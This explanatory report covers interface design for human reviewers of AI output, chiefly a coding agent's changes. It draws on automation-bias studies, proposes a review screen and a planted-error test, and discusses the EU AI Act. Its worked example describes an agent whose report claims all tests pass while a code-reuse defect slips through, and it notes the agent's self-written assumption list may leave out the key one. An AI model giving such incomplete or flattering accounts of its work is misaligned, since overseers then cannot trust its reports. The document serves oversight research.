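*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the order of steps more directly. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave its own rating, which was right for the first two cases and wrong for the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other judged it afterwards.

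| | Judged before seeing the AI's rating | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Correct on both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

The first group then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change it. In the case the AI got wrong, only 43% of them then gave the correct rating, compared with 34% of the other group when they first saw the AI's rating. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .26). In the first group, only 10 of 74 people adopted the AI's wrong rating, but 32 ended up at "medium", so the wrong advice seems to have left many of them unsure.

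An early judgement may therefore do little good if people can quietly abandon it. An interface could save the first judgement and send disagreements with the AI to a second person, but neither experiment tested this.

Another option is to make people answer a question before they accept the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. One group had to consider the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts. The difference was statistically reliable compared with the "what if" group (p = .008) but not compared with the control group.

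A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. In it, people asked about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of an accurate judgement (p = .002). The coding may be reversed, because the same analysis makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, while the raw scores show they were harder. If so, asking about assumptions improved accuracy compared with asking no question, but the published results do not settle whether the coding is reversed.

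### Details on request

Springer and Whittaker (2018) argue in *Progressive Disclosure* that an interface should start with a simple display and reveal more when people ask. They built a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a gauge, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Before trying them, 74 people expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. After using both, they split 37 to 37 on which they would rather use again.

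Thirteen people called the colours distracting, although workload ratings did not differ. A less obvious drawback of the gauge was that hiding the details also hid the mistakes. About a quarter of those who preferred it believed that it took the whole text into account, when both versions only added up scores for single words.

In a second study, the researchers interviewed twelve students, half of whom could see the coloured words only after they had finished writing and clicked a button. Neither study measured whether people caught wrong ratings, so the only evidence for showing details on request is participants' comments and preferences. The closest test of error detection is the meal experiment, which hid the AI's whole answer, not just its explanation, behind a button.

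Putting details behind a button also means that many people will never see them. In one of the fact-checking experiments, people seldom opened the source links. A button therefore suits details that a reviewer can safely skip.

### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes the least effort of these measures, since people read it once. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled 60 samples and got all ten of one kind wrong.

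| Experiment | Message | Errors on those ten samples, with message | Without message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 (243 people) | The same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

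In experiment 1, only the "20% wrong" message made a reliable difference, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The two wordings did not differ reliably. The messages did not affect accuracy when the AI was right, so they did not cause needless rejections. The general warning worked in experiment 2, but in experiment 3 it did not work while people had the AI's help. People without any AI in experiment 3 had an error rate of only 4%.

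Vicente and Matute also had people continue without the AI. In experiment 3, people who had been using the AI still made its characteristic mistake 15% of the time with the warning and 24% without it, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI. The warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning protected people. The researchers conclude that it did, because only the unwarned group did reliably worse than those who had never had the AI.

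The samples were easy enough that anyone who looked carefully could see the right answer. A warning may help less when a code reviewer is already looking carefully but does not know what to test.

### Explanations that adapt to trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed what people saw according to their current trust in the AI. Participants answered science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed patients from written symptoms. They decided alone, saw the AI's answer, decided again, learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

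The adaptive version gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5 and reasons against it when trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model and 30 people per group, distrustful people using this version rejected 44% of the right answers they had first disagreed with, down from 65%, and highly trusting people accepted 42% of wrong answers, down from 56%. Showing the explanations all the time worked less well. When the AI was overconfident, trusting people did worse if they always saw reasons against its answers than if they saw no explanation.

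Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In the first experiment, the reasons for an answer came with a 15-second wait, and in another experiment, a 10-second pause without an explanation also reduced overreliance among trusting people.

The larger obstacle is that the system needs an estimate of how much a person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating this from people's behaviour, and none detected high or low trust well. Their participants also learned the right answer within seconds, whereas a defect in accepted code may not appear for months.

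### A screen for reviewing a coding agent's change

Suppose a coding agent is asked to add discount codes to an online shop and to let each customer use a code only once. The software it writes loses the record of a customer's used codes when they log out, so anyone can log in again and reuse a code. The automatic tests pass because they apply a code only once.

The table shows how a designer might arrange the reviewer's screen.

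| When | What the reviewer sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First | The request, the code change, and the input and output of each test | People judged sentences better with evidence and no verdict |
| First | The agent's assumptions, with a question about whether they hold | People asked about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, though not reliably fewer than the control group |
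| First | Any command that deleted data or reached another system | People often leave links unopened |
| On request | The full action log and reasoning trace, in clickable steps | Some people find constant detail distracting, and students found more planted errors in interactive layouts than in plain text |
| After a first judgement | The agent's closing report and any AI checker's verdict and rationale | People judged 66% of defendants correctly before seeing a wrong AI rating and 37% after |

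The reviewer sees that a test applied the code SAVE10 once and the price fell by 10%. No test used it twice, so the reviewer can try that and find the defect. A reviewer who had read the agent's message first, "Discount codes work and all tests pass", might not have checked further.

Some direct evidence also supports withholding the AI's rationale. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasoning made people rely more on wrong AI suggestions about tutoring, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect.

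After making a first judgement, the reviewer can read the report and revise that judgement. To switch from rejecting the change to accepting it, they must record a test result that answers their objection or ask a colleague to decide. This rule is meant to prevent a drop like the one from 66% to 43% in the courtroom experiment, but it would also make false alarms slower to clear. The screen could show the agent's recent error rate, if the company knows it. The interface does not adapt to the reviewer's trust, because nobody has a good way to measure trust during ordinary work.

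Most of these results come from other tasks, and nobody has tested the whole design. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends making programmers stop and think when they accept a change, but notes that its rule for when to require this has not been tested on changes made by autonomous agents. The list of assumptions is also a weak point because the agent writes it and may leave out the one that matters. A redesigned action log built around such a list did not help people catch more errors.

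### Planting known errors

A company can test the screen by mixing changes with known defects into ordinary ones. It might collect 40 real defects that reviewers missed in the past, put each into a recent change, and confirm that the automatic tests still pass. The agent's report should read as it would if the agent had made the mistake itself. Reviewers should know that changes may contain planted defects but not which ones do, and the system must prevent anyone from releasing those defects.

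The company then randomly assigns reviewers to the old or new screen and compares the error detection rate, the false alarm rate and the time per review. The test needs a variety of defects, because hundreds of judgements of one defect show only how people respond to that defect.

The number of judgements depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, the number of judgements of planted errors needed for each screen is roughly

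n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 60% to 50%:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target. This assumes that every judgement comes from a different person. Judgements by the same reviewer tend to be alike, because some people are more careful than others, so each one adds less information. If each reviewer judges m planted errors, the total must grow by a factor of

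1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.1:

| Planted errors per reviewer | Judgements needed per screen | Reviewers needed per screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 546 | 110 |
| 10 | 741 | 75 |
| 20 | 1,131 | 57 |

Few companies have 150 reviewers to spare. They would need fewer if each person used both screens, in random order and with different defects on each, because each reviewer's results could then be compared with their own. A smaller company could also settle for detecting only a larger difference, such as a fall from 60% to 40%, which takes about a quarter as many judgements.

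The share of tasks with planted errors also matters. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in three of five tasks, which may make people more suspicious than they would be at work. Vicente and Matute planted them in ten of 60. At that rate, getting 390 judgements of planted errors requires 2,340 reviews per screen. The other 1,950 reviews give a fairly precise estimate of the false alarm rate, though experts should check each apparent false alarm in case the reviewer has found a real defect.

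### Reading the results

Suppose the test gives these invented results:

| | Report shown first | Report withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 50% | 60% |
| False alarms | 10% | 14% |
| Time per review | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Reviewers catch more errors when the screen withholds the report, but mostly because they reject more changes of every kind. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, found a similar pattern with real people. The format of an AI's advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. A company that counted only caught errors would mistake greater suspicion for better judgement. Telling reviewers to be stricter might have had the same effect without the extra minute.

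The new screen could still be worth using. Among 1,000 changes of which 50 are defective, reviewers using it would catch five more defects, but they would also raise 38 more false alarms and spend about 17 more hours reviewing. That is more than three hours per extra defect, which is little time to spend catching one that exposes customers' card numbers but a lot for one that misaligns a button.

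Asking reviewers which screen they prefer would be much easier, but their answers could easily favor the worse one. In the meal experiment, people handled the AI's wrong suggestions best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, participants found the two sets of questions together most helpful, but people who had only the question about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts. In all three experiments by Vicente and Matute, people who followed the AI's wrong advice more often also rated it as more helpful.

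Overseers' confidence doesn't show how many errors they catch, because people who miss an error usually don't know they missed it. Their preference for an interface doesn't show this either, but it is still worth recording, since people may avoid or rush through a screen they dislike.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make the output interpretable and to supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known limitations.

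Article 14 of the AI Act requires the people who oversee a system to be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system (quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). It also mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools" (quoted from INNOQ's AI Act browser), but it does not prescribe a particular screen design.

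The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the timetable for these requirements. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to other EU safety laws. Software that ranks job applicants would fall under Annex III, while an agent that writes code for a shop would normally fall under neither annex.

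A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a warning, but participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment were warned and still made eight times as many errors as people without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A planted-error test would give a regulator something more definite to examine, since it measures whether overseers catch anomalies.

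Neither article seems to require an interface to show everything at once. Article 13 covers what the organisation receives, and the organisation can keep weights, traces and complete logs for auditors without showing them to a reviewer who has seven minutes to check a change. Delaying the AI's verdict also seems compatible with Article 14, as long as the reviewer sees it before making a final decision and can open the other records when needed.

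If the shop finds that customers have been reusing discount codes, an auditor can search the agent's logs for every other feature that loses its records at logout. The company needs complete logs for that search, including the parts no reviewer opened.
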